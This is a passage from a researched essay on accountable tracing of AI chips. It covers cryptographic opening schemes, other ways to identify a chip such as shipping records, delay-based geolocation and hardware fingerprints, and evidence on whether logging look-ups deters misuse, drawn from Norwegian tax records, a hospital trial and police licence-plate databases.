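Kohlweiss and Miers also sketch a backward version that can reach reports already sent, although they prove security only for the forward one. The chip and the authority each hold half of the secret that opens the chip's reports. If the chip's half is α and the authority's is β, the certificate contains the key

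(gʳ, (gᵅ · gᵝ)ʳ)

and the secret is α + β. The authority can obtain α at a renewal without the chip noticing:

1. At enrolment, the chip gives the authority α in encrypted form. Only the chip can decrypt it.
2. At every renewal, the authority sends the chip one disguised ciphertext to decrypt. For most chips it contains zero. For a suspect's chip it contains α.
3. The chip decrypts it and proves that it did so correctly. The disguise prevents the chip from recognising what it decrypted.
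4. The authority removes the disguise. If it now has α, it adds β and can open the chip's earlier reports.
5. Later, the authority reveals the random number behind the disguise, which shows the owner what it asked for.

The authority quietly replaces the key when tracing starts or stops. A chip that knew the whole secret could detect this by testing whether the secret still worked, so the chip may hold only half of it.

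This version could open the March report if the inspector has a list of candidates. Suppose sales records link 400 chips to the building. At the July renewal, the authority obtains all 400 halves and tries the resulting keys on the report until one works. The owners of all 400 chips later learn about it. Without a list, the authority would have to do the same for all 200,000 chips. That would be mass unmasking, and every owner would have a record of it.

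The authority also needs the chip to come back to renew. Kohlweiss and Miers assume that suspects will usually keep using the system, for instance by logging in to their email again. But a smuggler who no longer needs the chip can unplug it. The authority would then have to work by elimination. If 399 of the 400 keys fail and the last chip never renews, that chip probably sent the report, as long as the list was complete.

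Finding everything one chip has sent takes more work, because the authority has to try the chip's key on every stored report. At a tenth of a millisecond per attempt, one machine would take about two hours to search a year of daily reports, 73 million in total, for one chip. Searching for all 200,000 chips would take it about 46 years. A thousand machines could finish in 17 days, so the computing time would slow a determined government but not stop it.

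A single request that obtains α also exposes every report since the two halves were created, because each renewal only disguises the same key again while the chip isn't being traced. Replacing both halves every year would limit the exposure, but older reports could then no longer be unmasked.

### Traceable doesn't mean opened

The later check shows whether the authority could have opened a chip's reports, but not whether it did. An owner whose chip was traceable in March gets the same answer whether the authority opened one report, all of them or none. An authority could also make every chip traceable and truthfully admit it afterwards. The method therefore needs a limit on how many traceable certificates the authority may issue, and a record of each report it opens from chips that have them.

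The authority can prove that it kept to such a limit. Kohlweiss and Miers suggest storing every disguised key in a public ledger, so that the authority can prove in zero knowledge that fewer than a certain share of them allow tracing. For chips, the authority could prove each month that at most 50 of the 200,000 certificates were traceable, without revealing which ones. Each chip should refuse a certificate whose key isn't in the ledger, since the authority could otherwise leave traceable certificates out of the count.

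Someone also has to make the authority reveal *r*. It may not do so unprompted, judging by the Houston surveillance orders that stayed sealed for years. A deadline would help, along with a rule that an owner who hasn't received *r* by then may assume the chip was traceable. The authority would then look no better for losing *r* than for revealing that the chip was traceable.

Delays are harder to handle here than with sealed orders. If the authority reveals *r* to the owners of 199,960 chips and asks the owners of the other 40 for more time, those owners will know they are under investigation. Making everyone wait for the slowest case would avoid this, but could delay the check by years. Alternatively, the authority could withhold *r* for 1,000 chips, including 960 random decoys. An owner still waiting would then have only a 4 per cent chance of being a suspect.

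Renewing each chip's certificate monthly means issuing 2.4 million a year for 200,000 chips, and an inspector may wait up to a month before tracing can begin. Daily renewal would shorten the wait, but a chip that lost its connection for a day couldn't send a valid report.

### Size, and protection against quantum computers

Kohlweiss and Miers describe their scheme as mostly of theoretical interest because each signature takes up 11 to 45 kilobytes. That would burden an email service, but if 200,000 chips each sent one report a day, the largest signatures would total 9 gigabytes a day, which is easy to store. This estimate doesn't cover how long a chip's small security processor would take to create the proof.

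A large quantum computer would be a bigger problem because it could calculate the blank key's secret and open every stored report, including those the authority had truthfully called untraceable.

*Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices* (Ling, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) presents the first version meant to resist quantum computers. This version relies on lattice problems, in which small random errors hide the solution to a set of equations. The authority still disguises a key by multiplying both halves by a random value, but also adds fresh errors. Ling and colleagues choose the numbers so that the total error stays small enough to round away during decryption.

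Accountability makes the signature larger. Its size grows roughly with the square of the security level, λ, so doubling λ makes the signature about four times as long. In a comparable scheme without accountability, the size grows roughly in proportion to λ. The extra length comes from proving that the chip encrypted its identity correctly with a key that the proof must also hide. This involves multiplying every number in one hidden list by every number in another.

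A cheat can pass a single round of the proof two times out of three, so getting the odds of successful cheating below one in 2¹²⁸ takes 219 rounds. Ling and colleagues call their scheme "far from being practical". It also leaves out time periods and the backward version, so a monthly system for chips would need further design work. The scheme depends on a trusted setup that creates the blank keys and discards their secrets. Anyone who kept those secrets could open "untraceable" reports, and the authority would still pass the later check.

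### Restricting the opener, or exposing each opening

Other schemes restrict openers without auditing them. In message-dependent opening, a second authority must issue a token for a particular message before the opener can identify who signed it. Ling and colleagues object that one token exposes everyone who signed the same message. This hardly matters for chip reports, because a fresh random number makes each one unique. They also object that the two authorities can identify the signer of any message if they collude, and this does apply to chip reports.

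*Group Signatures with Designated Traceability over Openers' Attributes* (Anada, Fukumitsu and Hasegawa, 2023) describes a scheme in which the signer chooses which openers can identify it. A chip owner could accept only openers run by courts, for example, but a smuggler would pick the opener least likely to cooperate with investigators. The group's manager keeps a master key that opens every signature, so the owner's choice gives no protection against the manager.

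More recently, Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues (2023) designed an auditable surveillance system meant to expose the opening itself, with possible uses in mobile networks and electronic payments. According to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2023), the system forces authorities to leave records they can't change whenever they use a backdoor. An independent auditor can then check whether each use was lawful, and the public can verify statistics. Andy Rupp, one of the designers, calls it a first concept with technical and legal problems still to solve.

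*PAPR* (2023) applies a similar idea to anonymous credentials, which let people prove they are entitled to something without giving their name. To learn who owns a credential, the authority must post a public request to an anonymous committee, so auditors can see whether it has made one. The authority can make the request long after the credential was used and doesn't have to pick suspects in advance. This would suit the March report better than forward tracing, but chip owners would again have to trust a committee.

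## Ways to identify a chip that never reach the log

An untraceable certificate protects a chip only from being identified with the opening key, and a log of openings records only uses of that key. An inspector can often work out where an anonymous report came from without the key, using the report's route over the network, the companies that handled the chip on its way to a data centre, or slight differences between its circuits and those of other chips. Some of this evidence identifies only the chip's owner, but that is usually what the inspector wants to know.

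### Sales and shipping records

An inspector who knows which building a report came from can look up who had chips delivered there. Avellar and Grunewald list the records that a shipment generates, including the export licence, the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipts. The Commerce Department's export bureau, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read the electronic export filings.

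The records show only what someone shipped, so they can't confirm what is in the building today. Commerce's general record-keeping rules don't require lists of the chips on site. Only data centres in a special pre-approval programme must keep such lists and report twice a year. Chips also become harder to trace with each sale, and they often pass through a distributor and a small reseller. Any of the documents could be forged. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Paper records therefore probably identify honest owners more reliably than they identify smugglers.

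Investigators can also track the package a chip ships in, which no cryptography inside the chip can prevent. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips.

### Network addresses and signal delay

Every report sent over the internet comes from a network address, and public registers show which company holds that address. The company may be the data centre's operator, or only a telecoms company that knows the customer's name. A chip could hide its address by sending reports through a relay, but the detour takes time, which spoils any location check based on signal delay.

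Such a check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures the time *t* until the reply. Signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or *v* = 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be no further away than

r = ½ · t · v

A reply after 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within 79 kilometres of the server that timed it. Timing from several servers gives a circle around each, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes a circle larger. Avellar and Grunewald warn of other tricks, such as using faster private fibre to make a chip seem closer than it is, or taking over the servers that do the timing.

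Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on rented chips. For an Nvidia B200, they used 169 volunteer-hosted probes around the world and discarded one that reported an impossible time. The others placed the chip within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. For an older V100, which had no reliable probe as close by, the figure was 270 kilometres. In a test with only 30 usable landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, too large to distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik. The network address decided between the two, because it belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms company.

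Locating a chip to within 44 kilometres can be enough to identify it if the area has only one large data centre. In a hub such as Singapore, it could leave many candidates. In the checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the chip answers with its own key, which identifies it even in a hub. The chip could use a group signature instead, so that its reply would reveal only its location.

Delay checks are likely to spread because the alternatives are weak or expensive. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studied the options with colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and his colleagues judged that only physical inspections and delay checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did.

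### The maker's own monitoring software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gives the chipmaker a more direct view. Nvidia says a program on each host computer sends data about its processors to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TechSpot describes a customer dashboard that goes from a world map down to individual sites and machines. PC Guide, relaying Reuters, reports that the software estimates location from signal delay, about as accurately as looking up a network address. The chip's identity is exact, though, because the software is meant to verify which chip it is running on.

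When Nvidia made the service compulsory for foreign companies that rent out AI computing, it announced that the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. None of these processors is anonymous to Nvidia. The hypothetical group has 200,000 chips, so the service already covers more than half that number.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the Chip Security Act against its critics, argues that companies rather than the government would hold location data under the act, and would contact the authorities only with credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would stop officials from browsing the data at will, but not the company's own staff. An owner might worry about the staff just as much, since a chip maker that knows how fast each customer is growing could use that in its next price negotiation.

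### Fingerprints in the hardware

Two chips of the same model are never perfectly identical, and software can measure some of the differences. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, use this to replace the chip's key, which an owner with the right laboratory equipment might extract. Their method works like this:

1. Before sale, the maker runs a test program on the chip with many different random numbers, called seeds, and stores the results.
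2. In the test, the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends partly on tiny differences from manufacturing. The seed decides which threads race and how long each one waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint.
3. Later, a server sends the chip one of the stored seeds. It compares the answer with the stored results and times the reply to check the location.

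Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200 processors with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as stored fingerprints and tried to match the other two against them. The closest stored fingerprint came from the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, it was right every time (95 per cent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100 per cent).

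Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of 200,000. Every chip in the test also had stored results, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often an unregistered chip would be mistaken for a registered one. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

Timing is a further problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 kilometres without its reply arriving late.

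Alpay and Alpay's experiment instead lets customers check that a cloud company has rented them the chip it promised. Their program measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory, and the resulting map serves as the fingerprint. On an RTX 5090, the map varied by a median of only 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. The maps also reveal the chip's model. For example, a B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and reading memory across the join takes 30 cycles longer.

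The customer then puts hashes of the program, its settings, the measurements and the location evidence into a small certificate, which anyone can check without a GPU. The hashes reveal later changes to the data, but they can't show that the original measurements were genuine.

Alpay and Alpay report telling two chips apart with 100 per cent accuracy, but the two were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They tested five chips, each a different model, and rely on earlier research for the claim that the method can separate chips of the same model. Their results therefore don't show that anyone could pick out one chip in a cluster of 10,000 identical ones.

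Fingerprinting works only while the chip runs the tester's program, so it can't identify the sender of a stored report unless the report contains a fingerprint. But the tester doesn't need the owner's permission beyond an ordinary rental. An agency could rent processors from a cloud company for an hour, record their fingerprints and rough location, and recognise them if it rented them again.

### Which of these a log could cover

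| Route | Who could log its use | What the log would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | The agency or company that runs the database | Copies that carriers and resellers hold |
| Network addresses | Whoever receives the reports | Anyone who looks at a stored address elsewhere |
| Delay checks | The operators of the timing servers | Conclusions that someone draws later from old results |
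| Monitoring software | The maker | Look-ups that the maker chooses to hide |
| Fingerprints | Whoever stores the registered results | Fingerprints that a renter recorded privately |

Databases are the easiest to bring under the same rules as the opening key. A registry could encrypt its entries and give the same five key holders shares of the decryption key, so that every look-up would first require a log entry. This protects owners only if nobody has another copy of the data, and several companies will always have copies of sales records.

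Owners can notice delay checks, unlike the other routes. A challenge has to cross the owner's network to reach the chip, so the owner can count the challenges and compare the total with the operator's log. Nobody can make the same count for network addresses. Whoever receives a report already has the address and can read it without any further step that a device could block.

### One opening, 10,000 chips

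These other routes also make each logged opening reveal more. A wiretap on one phone doesn't expose the neighbours' phones, but AI chips are kept together by the thousand, often in one building and under one owner. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips belongs to the invented group of 200,000, and each chip sends one anonymous report a day. The signatures don't link the reports, but the reports all come from the same network address and place, so the recipient can sort them together.

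An inspector now gets a court order and opens a single report from the pile. The key holders follow every rule.

| Where someone looks | What they find |
|---|---|
| The log | One new entry, for one report |
| The yearly count | 41 reports opened instead of 40 |
| The owner's mail | Nothing until the seal ends, then a notice about one chip |
| The inspector's desk | The owner of 10,000 chips and of the 3.65 million reports they send in a year |

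The inspector still doesn't know which chip sent which report. Sales records might list all 10,000 serial numbers, but they wouldn't show which number belongs to which report. This remaining anonymity hardly helps an owner who wanted to hide the cluster's size and location. The inspector has in effect identified 10,000 chips, although every way of counting openings gives a total of one.

If the whole group consisted of clusters like this, 20 openings would identify the owner of every chip. The 40 openings in the ordinary year could therefore expose the owners of all 200,000 chips, even though they directly identify only one chip in 5,000.

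The inference is less certain when several companies share a building. If one owns 6,000 chips and another owns 4,000, opening a single report might lead the inspector to attribute all 10,000 to the wrong company. An innocent owner could come under investigation because of a neighbour's chips, without the key holders opening any of its reports.

Designers could reduce the damage by putting less into each report. A report that gives only the country is harder to group with related reports than one that gives the building, provided that a relay also hides the network address. The order could also require the inspector to state how many other reports the opening would help to identify, and the authority could publish the yearly total separately. It shouldn't publish the exact number with each entry, because the whole industry could recognize the owner from a detail like "10,000 chips at one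 site".

### Few owners to choose from

Even an entry with few details can reveal the target when there are so few large owners. Suppose 20 companies own 10,000 chips each, and an entry names the court that approved the opening. If only two of the companies have data centres in the court's country, they and their competitors can put each one's chance of being the target at about one in two instead of one in 20. If one of the two has just missed a delivery date, its rivals may guess that it is the target and mention the investigation to its customers.

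A wiretap order from the same court would tell a suspect very little, because the country has millions of phone users. No cryptography can give an opening log that protection. Hiding the court's name and publishing in batches would help, as they do with sealed orders. But owners abroad have a strong interest in knowing which country's courts approve openings, so the authority would have to tell them some other way, perhaps in the yearly totals.

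### Owners in another country

A public record is most useful to people who can act on what they read. Citizens can vote out a government that abuses its powers, and a company can sue an agency in its own country. A foreign chip owner has no vote over the authority that keeps the log and may have no court that would hear a complaint.

The authority keeps some power over an owner outside its borders. Avellar and Grunewald explain that US export law applies to American chips wherever they are, so it also covers a foreign company that resells them. The Commerce Department can fine such a company on its own, though criminal cases require an indictment and extradition. To read the company's files or inspect its buildings, the authority usually needs the cooperation of the company's government. Reports that come directly from the chips appeal to the authority partly because they don't require that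 cooperation.

Foreign buyers also have a weak bargaining position. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region", but said the company would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped its customers get approval. Buyers who need the chips will accept a good deal of monitoring, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they trust it.

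Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules for their proposed sealed chips, with options ranging from the owner alone to a quorum of states. They think it would be extremely difficult to find a body that all the major powers trust, so they want a device that every side can inspect.

The owner's country could hold a share of the opening key. But if every key holder had to take part in an opening, that country could shield a smuggler by refusing. Running a witness for the opening log is a safer role, because a witness can't stop an opening or read a sealed order. The country's only remedy for an improper opening would still be a diplomatic protest.

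### China's questions to Nvidia in 2025

A distrustful foreign buyer may ask a chipmaker to explain the risk that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company sold to Chinese customers. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material, Xinhua (2025) reported.

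In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hidden controls would help hackers, but accepts optional monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent.

Within two weeks of Nvidia's denial, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had discouraged Chinese companies from using the H20, especially for government work. Security may not have been the only reason, since China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips. The Reuters report about hidden trackers in shipments, published around the same time, doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial, because a tracker in a crate isn't a feature of the chip. But a buyer worried about surveillance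 may not care about the difference.

Nvidia first presented its monitoring service as opt-in software that customers install themselves, but a year later made it a condition for some foreign customers. Those customers still know about the software, but they are less free to refuse it. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's staff had privately reacted to the Act's tracking requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of his MIT Technology Review interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia's ability to build such a feature doesn't mean that the H20 contained it, but a Chinese buyer can't easily check whether it did.

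An opening log wouldn't have satisfied the regulator, which wanted evidence that the chip had no hidden feature. A log can only record uses of a feature that everyone knows about. A buyer in China's position would first want to compare the chip's firmware with published source code and examine everything the chip sends out. Nvidia has published the source code of its monitoring program so that customers can audit what the program collects, but that code doesn't show them the firmware underneath or what Nvidia does with the data afterwards. Owners can also record all traffic that leaves their data centres and look for messages that no documented feature explains. If the messages are encrypted, owners can see that the chip sent something but can't read it.

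## Does being recorded deter misuse?

Even a complete opening log that nobody can falsify could protect no one if the officials who use the key don't mind appearing in it. Nobody can test this on chips yet, but tax offices, hospitals and police forces have recorded other kinds of look-up for years, and in a few cases researchers have measured whether people behaved differently once they knew someone was reading the records.

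### How large the penalty has to be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a decision in which people weigh what they might gain against what they might lose. On this view, an official won't misuse the opening key if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain

With an opening log, four things have to happen before an official suffers any penalty. The chances here are invented, and each assumes that the steps before it have happened:

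| Step | Chance | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The opening gets a log entry | 0.9 | The key holders skip the entry |
| Somebody reads the entry | 0.5 | Everyone assumes that somebody else will |
| The reader recognises it as improper | 0.4 | The stated reason sounds plausible |
| Somebody punishes the official | 0.5 | The employer prefers to avoid a scandal |

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.09

The penalty therefore has to exceed about 11 times the gain. That is easy when the motive is idle curiosity. A penalty of about $560 would deter an employee who would pay at most $50 to know whose chips are in a new data centre, and a formal reprimand probably costs more than that in lost promotions. But if a competitor offers an official $10 million for a rival's identity, the penalty would have to be as bad for the official as losing more than $111 million, and no court can take that much from a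 civil servant.

Improving one step at a time shows where effort would help most:

| Change | Chance of punishment | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 11 times the gain |
| Every opening gets an entry | 0.10 | 10 times |
| Somebody reads every entry | 0.18 | 5.6 times |
| Readers recognise every improper entry | 0.225 | 4.4 times |
| Punishment always follows | 0.18 | 5.6 times |

Witnesses, consistency proofs and sealed devices mostly make it more likely that an improper opening gets a log entry. If nine in ten improper openings already get one, recording the rest would barely change an official's incentives. These tools matter far more where key holders can easily open a report without logging it. If only one improper opening in ten got an entry, the penalty would have to be 100 times the gain to deter misuse.

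Officials respond to the chance of punishment they perceive, so an audit that nobody hears about has no deterrent effect. The formula multiplies that chance by the penalty, so halving one and doubling the other leaves the product unchanged, but real offenders don't seem to behave that way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime much more effectively than the length of the sentence. Most of that research is about street crime and policing, and officials with careers to protect may respond differently. Still, it suggests that an opening authority would do better to check more entries than to threaten longer prison terms.

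### Checking a sample of entries

Reading 40 entries takes an hour or two. Recognising an improper one takes longer, because an auditor has to obtain the sealed order, question the person who requested it and compare the reports that the key holders opened with those the judge allowed. Suppose the auditor has time to do this for 10 of the year's 40 entries, picked at random, and that two of the 40 are improper. The chance that the sample misses both is

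30/40 × 29/39 = 0.56

so it includes at least one of them 44 per cent of the time. The last column below assumes a hastier auditor, who recognises an improper entry only four times in ten:

| Entries audited | Chance of catching at least one, careful auditor | Hasty auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 10% |
| 10 | 44% | 19% |
| 20 | 76% | 36% |
| 40 | 100% | 64% |

An auditor who studies ten entries carefully catches more than one who rushes through 20. This log is small enough that the authority could probably have every entry audited carefully. At three working days per entry, 40 entries would take 120 working days, about half a year's work for one person.

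If the authority does use samples, it must not choose them or know the choice in advance. The auditor could select them using a public random value that appears after the year's entries are in the log. Large orders should always be included. The order to open 5,000 reports in the earlier example would be one of 41 entries, so a random sample of ten would miss it about three times out of four.

Covert security, which Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed in 2007, is a formal version of the spot check in cryptography. It is designed for participants who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it, whereas most protocols assume that participants either follow the rules or break them at every opportunity. A protocol with covert security guarantees that the other participants will catch a cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor.

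In one common method, a participant prepares ten copies of an encrypted calculation. Another participant picks nine at random, demands the secrets used to build them, checks that they were built correctly, and then uses the remaining copy. Someone who tampers with one copy succeeds only if that copy is the one left unchecked, so the chance of being caught, called the deterrence factor, is 0.9. Designers accept the remaining risk because near-perfect protection takes more computation. In 2012, Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi extended the method so that a participant who catches a cheat can also prove it to outsiders.

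An opening authority could commit to a deterrence factor by promising that an independent auditor will examine at least, say, half of all entries. That number would mean less than it does in a protocol, because an auditor may pass an improper opening that has a good cover story, while a protocol's check always catches a tampered calculation. Covert security also assumes that participants fear exposure, which is in doubt when they are government agencies.

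### Norway's tax lists

The largest measured effect comes from Norway, where tax records have been public since the 19th century. Until 2001, people had to ask in person at a tax office to see someone else's income. Then news media put the records on searchable websites. According to the economist Perez-Truglia, 40 per cent of adults reported using these sites in 2007, mostly to look up friends, relatives and other people they knew. One app ranked a user's Facebook friends by income.

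In 2014 Norway's government let everyone see who had searched for them in the tax records. News in English reports that they can see the searcher's name, postal address and date of birth. It quotes the tax agency's figures of 17 million searches in 2013 and just over 2 million a year later. The effect lasted, with 1.6 million searches in 2018 (The Local, 2019).

Most searchers risked only embarrassment, a much smaller penalty than a fine or a lost job. But the other steps leading to that penalty were close to certain. Every search left a record, and the person searched for, who cared most about it, was the one who read it. Perez-Truglia notes that almost as many people logged in as before, but most now came to find out who had searched for them. They could decide without an investigation whether a colleague had a good reason to check their salary.

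Norway made the change for the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group. It also introduced other limits at the same time, including, according to News in English, a minimum age of 16 and a cap of 500 on the number of people each user could look up. If a few heavy users made a large share of the searches, the cap alone could explain part of the fall. An 88 per cent drop is so large that visibility probably caused most of it, but the exact share is unknown.

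Visibility reduced snooping, but apparently most of the remaining searches weren't public-spirited. *Public disclosure of tax information* (Reck, Slemrod and Vattø, 2022) analysed about a million searches from 2014 and 2015. In about a quarter of them, the searcher shared a household or workplace with the person they looked up. Most searchers looked up people similar to themselves, while young people on low incomes also looked up celebrities and older, successful people. The paper concludes that people made most of these searches to compare themselves with others, not to catch tax cheats.

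Publishing the lists may also deter tax evasion. Thor Olav Thoresen of Statistics Norway, cited by The Local, estimates that this brings in about 500 million kroner a year in extra revenue. Reck and colleagues found no sign that people reported more income after discovering that someone had looked them up. They add that disclosure may still deter evasion even if hardly anyone searches for cheats, because somebody could. An opening log might deter misuse in the same way, since even a few readers could pose a credible threat of noticing it.

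The Norwegian result applies best to a key holder's employee tempted to open a report out of curiosity. The entry could name the employee to colleagues immediately and to the chip's owner when the seal ends. The parallel is otherwise weak. A chip's owner can't look up openings of its own reports while an order is sealed, and a government employee would be much less embarrassed to have a stranger learn their name a year later than to have a neighbour question them the next morning.

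### An email the same night

A hospital trial separates the effect of being recorded from the effect of knowing that somebody has read the record. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied a large American academic medical centre whose monitoring system flags staff who open the records of patients they aren't treating. Between January and July 2018 it flagged 444 employees. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the access to tell them that the system had identified them as viewing a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. It did not contact the other 225.

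| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

The hospital's system recorded everyone's access the same way. Being recorded alone didn't stop two-fifths of the unwarned employees, 90 people, from committing further violations, and they averaged more than three each. The hospital punished nobody until the trial ended, so the warned employees were reacting to the message and whatever they expected to follow it.

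The paper's title calls the trial "nonrandomized", but according to the text, the hospital picked the warned employees at random. The methods section describes a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from a different paper. One of the three authors works for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. A gap between 2 and 40 per cent is still unlikely to be an accident, but these issues are a reason to want a second trial.

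The trial also measured only repeat offences by people the system had already caught, so it can't show whether warnings deter a first offence. In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the first one, so much of what the emails prevented was people returning to a record that already interested them. Someone who wants to unmask a particular chip's owner may need to do so only once and may never be able to do it again.

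An opening authority could copy the hospital's method with little effort. Within a day of each entry, an outside auditor could write to the people who requested and carried out the opening, asking a question that shows the auditor has read the entry. At 40 openings a year, that is less than one message a week. Like the hospital's emails, the messages would deter people who fear their employer, but they would have little effect on staff whose employer had ordered the misuse.

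### Police databases and licence-plate readers

Police officers still misuse databases that have logged searches for decades. In 2016 the Associated Press collected disciplinary records from agencies across the United States. It counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which someone resigned, was fired or was suspended after misusing a database, and more than 250 with lighter consequences.

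Those figures cover only misuse that someone noticed. In 2013, Minnesota's legislative auditor used the search log of the state's driver records to estimate that more than half of the police users may have made questionable searches. Anne Marie Rasmusson, a former officer there, asked the state who had viewed her record and learned that more than 100 officers had done so, over 400 times in total. Those searches were already in the log, but nobody had read the entries, much as happened with the false certificates for 1.1.1.1.

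Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that photograph every passing car, and police can search the pooled results nationwide. Its software asks officers for a reason or a case number. Since 2025, outsiders have been reading the logs of these searches in bulk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, used public-records requests to obtain details of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025.

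The logs exposed improper use. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had searched with derogatory or stereotyping terms for Romani people, often without naming any suspected crime. In another analysis, EFF argues that police use the network well beyond specific criminal investigations because they don't need a warrant. Individual officers have also used it for personal reasons. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026), compiled for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against government overreach, lists more than 100 incidents involving licence-plate readers, including romantic stalking and wrongful stops. TechSpot's *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras* (2026) describes accusations that officers tracked women.

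These officers made their searches even though the software logged them. Logging therefore doesn't stop everyone, but it may still deter some. Nobody knows how many officers decided against a search because it would be logged, and there is no similar network without a log for comparison.

A patrol officer in Alpharetta, Georgia, ran 85 searches to track two fellow officers, one of them a former romantic partner, according to DeFlock The USA's *85 Searches* (2026), a report on a site that campaigns against the cameras. If an auditor had checked a random one in 20 searches and recognised the bad ones, the officer would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of getting through the first 84 unnoticed. The case isn't typical, because such a campaign picks out the worst ones, but it shows how long misuse can continue when nobody samples the log.

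Reading the entries often doesn't help, because the reasons are too vague to distinguish a stalker's search from one by an honest officer in a hurry. Many officers type only "investigation", "crime" or "missing person", and, as the ACLU of Oregon points out, nothing checks whether the reason is true. The campaign site Ban the Cams' *Waukesha Sheriff Flock system data raises questions* (2025) reports more than 6,700 searches by one Wisconsin sheriff's department that gave only "investigation" as the reason.

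A record of who searched for whom may not be enough to show whether a search was misuse. A detective in Milton lost his job after running his wife's number plate seven times. DeFlock The USA's *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026) reports that his lawyer says it was a medical emergency, and that the system had no way to distinguish an emergency from misuse. Someone had to look at facts outside the log to decide which it was.

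The logs became less informative after people started to read them. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes an officer's reply to a records request, which says that Flock removed officers' names, number plates and vehicle details from its network audit logs on 11 December 2025 to protect officers and active investigations. The same article reports that Flock also replaced the free-text reason for a search with a menu of approved reasons. Van Pelt, who writes for the same site, reports that police agencies black out further details before they release their logs and that the released files contain apparent duplicates.

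An append-only log would not have prevented this, because its operator can still record less in new entries. The law that sets up an opening log would therefore need to list the required fields, and it should require public notice of any change to them. A fixed list of reasons can be acceptable, but each code needs to be backed by a sealed order that an auditor can read. Otherwise readers will learn no more from the code than from the word "investigation".

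A small opening authority has 40 entries to explain, compared with 12 million for Flock's customers, so a reviewer can reject any entry that lacks a specific reason. But the entries hide the chip's owner, so only an auditor with access to the sealed files, and not the public, can spot the equivalent of a detective searching for his wife.

### When recording made no measurable difference

Reformers also expected body cameras to improve police officers' behaviour. An early trial in Rialto, California, with 54 officers, found about half as many uses of force on shifts with cameras as on shifts without them. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock then ran a much larger trial in Washington, D.C., published in 2019. They assigned cameras at random among 2,224 officers and found no difference that they could distinguish from chance in use of force, complaints from the public or the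 other outcomes they measured.

There are several possible explanations. Officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, so both groups may have behaved as if they were being filmed. The department might also have had less misconduct to prevent. And cameras produce far more footage than anybody will watch, so officers may have had a very high chance of being recorded but a very low chance of anyone watching the recording.

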